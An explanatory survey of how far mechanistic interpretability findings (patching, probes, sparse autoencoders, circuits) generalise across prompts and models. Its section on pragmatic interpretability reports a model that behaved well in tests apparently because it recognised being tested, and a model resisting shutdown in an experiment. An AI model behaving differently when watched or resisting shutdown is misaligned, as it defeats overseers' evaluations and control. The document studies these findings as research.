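# How far mechanistic interpretability findings apply to other models and to deployed chatbots

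## What does a mechanistic interpretability result say?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not choose what the network learns. Training produces a very large collection of numbers that together can translate a letter or fix a program, but it does not explain how they do so. Researchers in this field try to work that out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and then test those hypotheses.

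Each finding comes from testing a particular network, on inputs someone chose, with a method that misses some things. Whether it applies to another network or to a deployed chatbot depends first on what the experiment established about the original network on those inputs.

### From text to the next token

The networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

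In a single round, the model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers, often dozens of them, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has several attention heads side by side. For every position, each head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, then brings over a mix of information in those proportions. The MLP works on each position separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) sets out these steps in equations.

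Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. For one token position, with $h_\ell$ for the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ for the summed output of the attention heads and $m_\ell$ for the output of the MLP:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the components have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call this view central to the field, because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from single components. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, which makes the split approximate.)

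After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so the gap between two logits determines how many times as likely one token is as the other. With a gap of 3, the higher-scoring token is $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely.

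A model's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same whatever text comes in. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance as a network with a particular architecture, starting parameters and training data. By that definition, two networks with the same architecture and training data are different instances if they began training from different random parameters.

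Chatbot developers usually train a model in two phases. They first train it to predict text, which produces the base model. They then train it to act as an assistant, which changes the weights again and produces the post-trained model. Users interact with a deployed system, which combines a post-trained model with a system prompt, tools, filters and other components.

### Features, circuits and the methods that find them

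Single neurons are poor units to study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features instead, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent concepts.

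A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. In the fragment "Mr D urs ley was thin and bold. Mr D", the name "Dursley" is split into three tokens. At the position of "urs", one attention head records that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer uses that record to raise the logit of "urs".

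Researchers can look for a feature by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the information can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy did not indicate how much the property mattered for behaviour.

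Probes need a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network, with an encoder $\phi$ that turns an activation vector $a$ into a long list of mostly zeros and a decoder $\psi$ that rebuilds $a$ from the list. Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \psi(\phi(a)) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \phi(a) \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises switching on many entries at once. Each entry is a candidate feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that switch it on. Nothing in this objective forces a unique answer, a point that Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, press hard. There is direct evidence for the worry. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, recount an experiment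 with SAEs of different sizes on the same model, in which about a third of the larger one's features were absent from the smaller one. That does not make the features imaginary, since a bigger dictionary may simply catch more. It does mean that a list of "the model's features" is partly a fact about the SAE.

Activation patching changes the model's computation instead of just observing it. The experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes a version with three runs. The clean run uses a normal prompt, and the corrupted run uses an altered prompt that leads to a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with a single activation replaced by its value from the clean run. Ablation is a cruder, related method in which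 the experimenter sets an activation to zero or to its average.

Steering is also an intervention. The experimenter adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations at some layer while the model generates text. If adding the vector makes a model turn down harmless requests, the vector can be used to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues accept this but caution that the vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the model's ordinary refusals may not depend on it. Such problems do occur in practice. In a case that Lin and Liu recount, researchers patched the direction that seemed to hold a known feature and got the behaviour change they expected. They then activated a direction at right angles to it, in the same subspace, and got the same change.

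### A patching experiment in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

1. On the clean prompt the logit difference is +3, so "Paris" is about 20 times likelier than "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations.
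2. On the corrupted prompt it is −1, and "Rome" is now ahead.
3. On the corrupted prompt again, but with the output of one middle-layer MLP, at the last token of the landmark's name, replaced by the saved clean value, it is +2.

The usual score divides the change that the patch caused by the whole distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{2-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{3}{4}$$

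For this pair of prompts, patching in the clean activation at one place restored 75% of the effect. This is causal evidence, because the experimenter changed only that activation and held the input fixed.

The MLP's saved output already reflects what earlier layers did with the words "Eiffel Tower", so the 75% score includes their contribution and can't be credited to the MLP alone. Another component could also score 75%, and the scores need not add up to 100%.

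The score also does not show whether the model needs this component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish denoising from noising. Denoising, the experiment above, tests whether a clean activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and tests whether the behaviour breaks. The two can give opposite results. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, denoising either one restores it, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works. If the answer requires both, noising either one breaks it, and denoising only one does not restore it. Real networks contain redundant components. Some "backup" heads become active only when an experimenter disables the head that normally does the job, and in one study they replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

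Patching between the two prompts cannot reveal what makes the model produce a place name at all, because both prompts ask for a place and that part of the computation is the same in both runs.

Patches with different effects can get the same score, because the metric uses the difference between two logits. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" had logits of 11 and 12 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises "Paris" to 14 gives a difference of +2. So does a patch that leaves "Paris" at 11 and lowers "Rome" to 9, which might just damage the model without recovering the fact. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual logits. The score can also fall outside the range of 0% to 100%, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out in defining its own version. For example, a patched difference of +4 would give 125%.

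Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter in practice. They patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, while it completed facts like the one above. When they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's embedding, the effect of patching peaked sharply around layer 16. When they swapped in another landmark instead, the peak was much weaker. Across settings, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with swaps. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that never occur in normal use. An experimenter who used only noise would therefore have reported a sharply localised store of facts, a conclusion they might not have reached using only swaps.

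Concluding "this is the circuit" from a patching score requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu list three: that the patched components cover every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a normally inactive parallel circuit, and that the metric reflects the property of interest. Of the ten well-known papers they reviewed, none had a section stating its assumptions, though six discussed them in part. The sample was small and hand-picked, and only one person coded it, so these counts can't be generalized to the field.

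### The coordinates of a result

The example involves a model, a pair of prompts, a place in the network, a method and a metric. Every result in this field involves these five choices, even if they aren't in the headline, and changing any one of them can change the result.

Two experiments show how different the values can be. Zhang and Nanda also studied indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model outputs "Austin", and they wanted to find out whether it first identifies the state as Texas. They trained a more interpretable stand-in for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, and used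 it to trace a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones in the original model, the output changed to "Sacramento".

| Coordinate | Indirect objects | The capital of Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Model instance | GPT-2 small | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Inputs | 500 sentences built on one pattern | One prompt, with variants such as Oakland for Dallas |
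| Place in the network | The output of each attention head, one at a time | Groups of features across the layers |
| Method | Activation patching, with two ways of corrupting the prompt | Tracing in a stand-in model, then suppressing or swapping features in the original |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability and a measure of change in the whole output distribution | Changes in other features and in the next token |

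The result of the first experiment also depended on the method. For each metric, the two ways of corrupting the prompt identified different sets of attention heads as important. With logit difference as the metric, both detected only one of the three heads that an earlier, more laborious analysis had found to copy the right name to the output.

A result like "head 1 in layer 3 does this" is meaningful only within one model instance, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott stresses.

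Sound results can seem contradictory when papers leave out the conditions under which they were obtained. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about how a network produced the same behaviour. It took a third study to establish that both were partly right, and that they couldn't be compared because their experimental methods differed.

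### Four claims that run together

Someone who reads about the Dallas experiment could come away with any of these beliefs:

- On this prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku usually answers questions of this sort in two steps.
- Language models in general answer them in two steps.
- The chatbot I use answers them in two steps.

The experiment supports the claim about this prompt, but the two-step route through Texas is only part of how the model reaches its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that this route coexists with a "shortcut" from Dallas to Austin. Anthropic adds, in its plain-language account of the research, that the method captures only a fraction of the model's total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

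A single case can still refute the claim that something never happens. Lindsey and colleagues, who call their cases "existence proofs", found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for candidate rhyme words such as "rabbit" were active before the second line began, and that changing those features changed how the line ended. This refutes the view that language models never plan beyond the next word, but it doesn't establish how common such planning is. The researchers suspect that similar mechanisms exist beyond their examples but write that they "cannot guarantee it".

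Published papers are often less careful with their verbs. Joshi and colleagues went through 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and compared the evidence behind each with the wording. About half could bear a stronger reading than the evidence allowed. One recurring pattern was a finding on a single set of inputs that the paper then stated without that limit. (The exercise depends on how one reads words such as "encodes", and they present it as a pilot study of language, not as a count of false results.)

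To generalise from one prompt to how a model usually does a task, one needs to know how often the mechanism appears across the prompts that people would count as that task. A case that researchers selected because it worked is almost no evidence of this. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of success stories. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they could not tell whether the tool had missed the features or the model had not planned. Averaging over many prompts helps, but it can hide differences between them. A mean patching score of 75% could come from a component that restores 75% of the behaviour on every prompt, or from one that restores all of it on three prompts in four and none on the fourth. The average also covers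 only the kind of prompt tested. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching does not show how a model behaves outside the distribution of prompts used. Some circuits fail when the same task is worded differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, sets out several kinds of evidence that together make a strong case for a circuit. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to examples not used to find the circuit.

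Testing one model on more prompts does not show whether a finding applies to other models. Trott distinguishes research that describes an individual case from research that generalises, and most work on circuits looks like the first in its methods but aims at the second. Generalising requires a sample and a reference class, which is the set of models the finding is meant to apply to. A study of Claude 3.5 Haiku has a sample of one model. Its reference class could be other Claude models, all transformers of about that size, or every language model, and each would require a different sample. Nobody has settled which differences between models matter for their mechanisms, so it is unclear what a representative sample would be. Generalising is still possible. Researchers have examined many models and found that some mechanisms, such as induction circuits, appear in many of them.

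The claim about one's own chatbot has to be assessed separately from the others, because a mechanism could be peculiar to Claude 3.5 Haiku and still operate in every product that runs on that model, or be common among language models and missing from the one behind a given app. The claim depends on whether the product's network has the same weights as the one in the experiment, and whether the user's question, together with the instructions and documents that the product adds to it, puts the network into the state that the researchers studied. The Dallas experiment, for example, used a nine-word fragment with no other text, and few people type prompts like that into a chatbot.

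## Does a result hold for the same model on other prompts?

Changing only the wording or layout of the prompt, while keeping the same model and task, is the mildest test of whether a finding generalises. If a circuit explains the model's answers with one phrasing but not another, it doesn't fully explain how that model does the task.

### One task, more than one circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on a large scale. They used GPT-2 small and two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose developers had trained them as assistants. There were four tasks:

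- indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary;
- entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which lettered box and the model has to name the object in one of them;
- addition, as in "10 + 50 =";
- sequence completion, which means continuing a repeated list of names.

They left out tasks that a model could not do reliably, so only Llama did addition, and GPT-2 small did no entity binding.

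They wrote several variants of each task, 32 in all, each changing one thing. Some added people or boxes. Others changed the word order, the phrasing or the box asked about, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". They then searched for a circuit on each variant separately, using 600 prompts. To do this, they estimated how much each connection between components (an "edge") contributes to the logit difference, averaged the estimates over the prompts, and kept the top 5% of edges.

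To find out how well a circuit works, they ran it on 200 new prompts and replaced everything outside it with activations from a different prompt. Its faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. The formula has the same form as the patching score in the Eiffel Tower example. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully replaced model scores 0. Scores outside that range also occur.

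To test whether the circuit from variant A transfers to variant B, the researchers ran both circuits on B's test prompts and compared their scores. They counted the transfer as a failure only if A's circuit scored lower than B's by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain, typically about 6 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
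|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. That share depends on which variants the researchers happened to write, so it doesn't estimate how often circuits transfer in general. Three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, nearly all of them from two series of prompts, one with two to eight boxes and one that asks about each of eight positions in turn. The differences between tasks are more informative. Every sequence-completion pair transferred both ways, but only 3 of 21 pairs did for the indirect-object task, whose circuit is among the most studied in the field.

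The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. On Qwen, with eight boxes in the prompt, the circuit from questions about the first box scored 0.80 on its own test prompts. It scored only 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit from last-box questions scored 0.93 on them. The last-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box questions, so there was no loss in the other direction. Rai and colleagues suggest that in results like this, the last-box mechanism might include everything that first-box questions require, plus something more, or the two kinds of question might use different mechanisms that share some parts.

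Some pairs may transfer only one way because one of the circuits is poor. On two-box prompts with full stops instead of commas, the circuit found from those prompts scored only 0.45, while the comma circuit scored 1.07. On comma prompts, the full-stop circuit scored 0.53 and the comma circuit scored 1.10. By the rule above, this is a one-way transfer, but the full-stop circuit did not explain even its own variant well. Rai and colleagues also caution that a drop can mean that a variant is harder for the model, not that the model uses another mechanism.

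The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y" in the indirect-object task caused a failure in both directions in all three models. Some of the seven failed only narrowly. In one direction of one pair, the shortfall was 5.9 points against a threshold of 5.3.

The number of edges two circuits shared only weakly predicted whether they transferred. The usual measure of overlap, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Two random sets of edges of this size would score 0.026, so even circuits that failed on each other's prompts had many edges in common. Two circuits from separate halves of a single variant's prompts scored only 0.58,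 which means that about a quarter of each circuit's edges changed when only the sample of prompts changed.

The usual check, a high faithfulness score on the whole dataset, can miss all of this. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama. The separate circuits for the two tasks were useless on each other's prompts, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the separate circuits on their own tasks, and 98% of its edges came from one or both of them. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no sign that it covered two mechanisms. (With a cruder search method, the effect appeared in seven of nine combinations of model and task pair, so it doesn't happen every time.)

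To address this, they group the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then search for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from a random split.

### Three tests passed and a fourth failed

Researchers often want to say what a single component does, for example that an attention head selects which operation to perform in an arithmetic problem. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined how much evidence such a claim needs. The study used three assistant models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It gave them five kinds of short problem, about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times, with 25 prompts of each kind. There were four tests:

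1. Necessity. Set the head's output to zero and check whether the model gets worse at one kind of problem in particular.
2. Decodability. Train a probe to read the kind of problem, or the operation, from the head's activation.
3. Reversal. Ablate the head everywhere, then restore its normal activation at the prompt's tokens only, or at the answer's tokens only, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
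4. Transfer. Copy the head's activation from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another, and check whether the model switches operation.

A head in Qwen's first layer ranked highest for clock-time problems. Ablating it together with the next four heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less likely. The largest drop for any other kind of problem was 0.486. Restoring the first-layer head at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. Probes on Qwen's selected heads identified the kind of problem with 77% to 91% accuracy.

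All of this fits the idea that the head passes on an instruction to add or to subtract. Quirke then copied the head's activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. Unrelated candidate answers, including impossible times, also became more likely. The activation carried over something general about the first prompt, with no sign that it carried the instruction to add.

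In Quirke's summary, eight heads or sets of heads across the three models had their effect at the prompt's tokens and passed the first three tests, but none of the eight passed the fourth.

These results are consistent because the tests rule out different things. Setting a head to zero removes everything it carries, so the damage shows that something there mattered but not what it was. A probe can pick up any difference between the prompts, including one that the model never uses. Restoring the head's activation in the same prompt puts back exactly what the ablation removed, so it would work equally well if the head carried the operation, the format of the answer or a bit of everything. Only the transfer test puts the activation into a prompt that calls for a different operation, so only its result depends on whether the activation means "add" outside its original context.

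These models may still contain a transferable signal despite the failures. The full transfer test covered only attention heads, in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, so the signal could be in the MLPs or spread over many components. Quirke also checked whether this kind of intervention could detect a signal known to exist. Adding a vector for a comparison task to Qwen raised its success from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not state the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. Overriding an instruction is therefore harder than supplying a missing one, and all the failed transfers were attempts to override one.

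### Effects that the experiment creates

A patch can also change the answer by a route that the model does not normally use. Researchers call a convincing but misleading result from a method an interpretability illusion. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an early example, in which researchers interpreted neurons by the texts that activated them most and got conflicting answers on different datasets. Their own example is more troubling because it affects a causal experiment.

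It arises when the experimenter patches a single direction instead of a whole component. With $a_A$ and $a_B$ for the activations on two prompts, and $v$ for a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation has just two entries. The first is 2 on prompt A and −2 on prompt B, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 on both prompts. Patching the whole activation turns $(-2, 0)$ into $(2, 0)$, and the output stays the same. Now patch only along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

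$$(-2, 0) + 2\sqrt{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) = (0, 2)$$

The second entry is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt, and the answer changes. The patch has used a difference that has no effect to activate a normally dormant pathway, which makes the diagonal seem to hold the feature that distinguishes A from B.

Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions are probably common in MLPs, whose internal activations have many directions that later layers ignore. Researchers often look for the direction that changes the answer most, and that search can find an illusory one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching such a direction in the indirect-object task lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP scored −8% on the same measure. A direction that has more effect than the component containing it is a warning sign but not proof, because Makelov and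 colleagues also found a direction that had more effect than patching the whole state and that other experiments confirmed. Researchers disagree about how often the illusion occurs in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

The activation $(0, 2)$ is off-distribution, meaning the network doesn't reach it on ordinary text. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on software for studying reward models, points out that setting an activation to zero has this problem by construction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found such activations to be common in patching and in SAE reconstructions. They are harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation, but misleading if they switch on a dormant pathway. Using activations from real prompts reduces the risk. Checking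 that the patched activation has a normal size is not enough, because a patch along a learned direction can activate a dormant pathway without making an unusually large change.

A dormant pathway does not affect how the model processes unmodified text. A result that depends on such a pathway therefore cannot be used to predict the model's behavior on a new prompt, or even on the original prompt.

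The choice of metric can mislead even when the patches are sound. Suppose that "Paris", "Rome" and "London" are the only candidates for the next token, with logits of 10, 11 and 10. One patch lowers "Rome" to 8, and another raises "Paris" to 12. The first patch has the larger effect on the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome", improving it by 3 while the second improves it by 2. But the second has the larger effect on the probability of "Paris", raising it from 21% to 67% while the first raises it only to 47%. The metrics disagree because the first patch leaves "London" as likely as "Paris", and the logit difference doesn't include "London".

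In Quirke's study, ablating the five heads selected for arithmetic in Qwen damaged arithmetic seven times as much as any other kind of problem, measured by log-probability. But only 9% of arithmetic answers became wrong, compared with 10% in the worst-affected comparison group, which was mostly clock times. The claim that these heads are specific to arithmetic therefore holds only under the first metric. Metrics do sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) traced how models follow instructions using two very different metrics and found nearly the same heads and neurons with both.

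### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using the causal hierarchy, a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three levels are association (whether A goes along with B), intervention (whether changing A changes B), and counterfactuals (whether, in one particular case, B would have been different if A had been). Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim on a higher one.

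The probe result for Qwen's clock-time head is associational and supports the claim that the kind of problem can be read from the head's activation. Ablating and restoring the head are interventions, and they support the claim that changing the head changes the answers on average over these prompts. The claim that "on this prompt the model subtracted because this head signalled subtraction" is counterfactual. Testing it requires knowing what to hold fixed and which activation would have signalled addition and nothing else.

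Nobody can rerun a patient's illness without the drug, but anyone with a neural network's weights can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything else the same. The rerun shows what would have happened with a particular vector, but to learn what would have happened with "the signal for addition", the experimenter first has to know which vector that is. Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when patching gives a true counterfactual.

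In this example, the hierarchy can't separate Quirke's transfer test from the ablation that the head passed, because both are interventions and so are on the same level. To separate them, Joshi and colleagues add the idea of identifiability, since evidence of the right kind can still fit several explanations. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. "This head carries the operation" and "this head carries general context" predict the same results for the first three tests, but different results for the transfer test with its controls.

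In November 2026 Hu and colleagues proposed what they call a logic of inference, drawing on how neuroscientists learned to reason about brains. It has five principles, plus a preliminary one about measurement. Researchers are meant to revisit them as evidence comes in. Each can be phrased as a question about the same attention head.

| Question | Answer for the clock-time head |
|---|---|
| How much depends on the measurement? | Not settled. The evidence uses log-probabilities, and for arithmetic a count of wrong answers gave a different picture. |
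| Is this the right kind of part to study? | Unknown. Quirke tested transfer in heads, but not in MLPs or in directions in the residual stream. |
| Does the model use the information that a probe can read? | The head matters, but possibly for other information that it carries. |
| What does the part do? | "Selects the operation" made a prediction that failed. "Carries broad context" fits the results. |
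| How do the parts work together? | Partly known. This head matters at the prompt's tokens and the second head on the list at the answer's tokens. How they depend on each other is unknown. |
| What stays the same when conditions change? | Unknown beyond 25 prompts in fixed templates. |

This scheme is more useful than the causal hierarchy on the fourth question, because it separates whether a component matters from whether it has a particular role. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing at once when one brain region is silenced but recover after permanent damage to the same region. The birds stop singing partly because the silencing disrupts other regions downstream, so the result doesn't show that the silenced region produces song. Hu and colleagues propose stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then working out what should change under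 an intervention and what should stay the same, as Quirke does with controls.

Hu and colleagues support their principles with past cases but do not test whether studies that follow the principles produce findings that hold up better on new prompts. They also do not say how many prompts or conditions are enough, so two researchers could both follow the principles and still disagree about how far a result extends.

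### Is a complete explanation necessary?

Some practitioners doubt that the field should put so much effort into complete explanations. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* similarly argues that researchers should judge explanations partly by what they make possible.

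The team's leading example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers' understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete, but the result still showed that the tests had been falsely reassuring.

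Sometimes researchers can test an explanation of a model's behavior without analyzing its internals. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in an experiment, researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that the prompt had left unclear which of two instructions took priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, and after that the model always complied. This was a causal test of their explanation, though it intervened on the prompt and not on the model's internals.

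Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if whatever produced it also operates beyond that task. Both sides can cite the same Google DeepMind result. The team expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The team sees this as showing the value of trying things out, since months of improving the autoencoders' technical scores had not revealed the problem. Joshi and colleagues see a failure that one would expect from their framework, because the training data did not determine which features should generalise.

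The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception, and it advises researchers to ask what happens on a different distribution of data. It also accepts predicting the outcome of an intervention as a proxy task, which would include Quirke's transfer test. The two sides disagree more about where understanding comes from. A critic in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that scientific breakthroughs usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have planned them by estimating how useful they would be. The team concedes that this might be true and wants some researchers to keep working that way.

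How much explanation is needed depends on how the result will be used. A probe on Qwen's heads might be good enough to flag clock-time problems even if nobody knows what the heads do, provided it keeps working on prompts unlike the 25 in the study. Using the first-layer head to switch the model from subtraction to addition would require knowing more. The Sonnet case falls in between. The 8% figure is informative only if the steering vector removed the model's recognition of the test and did not cause the bad behaviour in some other way. Checking this means finding out what the vector does inside the model, which Google DeepMind calls a core difficulty of such work.

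## When do two models have the same mechanism?

Suppose a researcher looks for the parts of a small language model that attach adjectives to nouns, and finds that attention heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 seem to do it. Trott uses this invented case in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* to ask what anyone could conclude about other models. The finding as stated supports almost no conclusions about them. If someone trained the same design again from different starting parameters, we would have no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 to do that job.

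A head's number within its layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up the outputs of all its heads. Swapping the weights of heads 1 and 2 would not change the sum, so the model would give the same answers. The layer number is more informative because a head can use only what earlier layers have added.

Two models can therefore have the same mechanism at different locations in their networks. Matching behaviour is not enough to establish that they share a mechanism, since different circuits can produce the same answers.

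### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out the optimistic view in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on image classifiers. Their universality hypothesis is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had found that four networks of different designs all had neurons that detect curves at a particular angle, and neurons that detect fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other. Some of these features also appeared in networks trained on a different set of photographs.

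"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its evidence that the same features form in different vision models anecdotal, and notes that the features might only be correlated. For example, a neuron for fur in one network and a neuron for dogs' bodies in another would respond to many of the same photographs, even though they are different features. To rule this out, researchers would have to establish what several features represent and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. They would then have to show that similar weights connect the features in each model.

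The essay describes three possible outcomes. If the hypothesis is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table" of features that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". If it is partly true, some lessons would carry over between models, and researchers would have to learn others from scratch for each one.

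### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for comparing mechanisms across neural networks. Neuroscientists face a similar problem because no two brains are alike, and they compare cells by gene expression, function, timing and connections.

| Axis | What has to match | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the component does | Heads that do X exist in every model tested. |
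| Position | Its layer, counted from the start or as a fraction of the total | Heads that do X are halfway through the layers. |
| Development | When it appears in training | Heads that do X appear after 2 billion tokens. |
| Relation | How it connects to other components | Heads that do X are in the layer right after heads that do Y. |
| Configuration | The geometry of its weights or activations | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space. |

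Only function is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same. The other axes describe how closely the circuits resemble each other, and a finding can hold on one axis but not another. Induction heads match across models on every axis except configuration, which, as far as Trott knew, nobody had yet examined for these heads.

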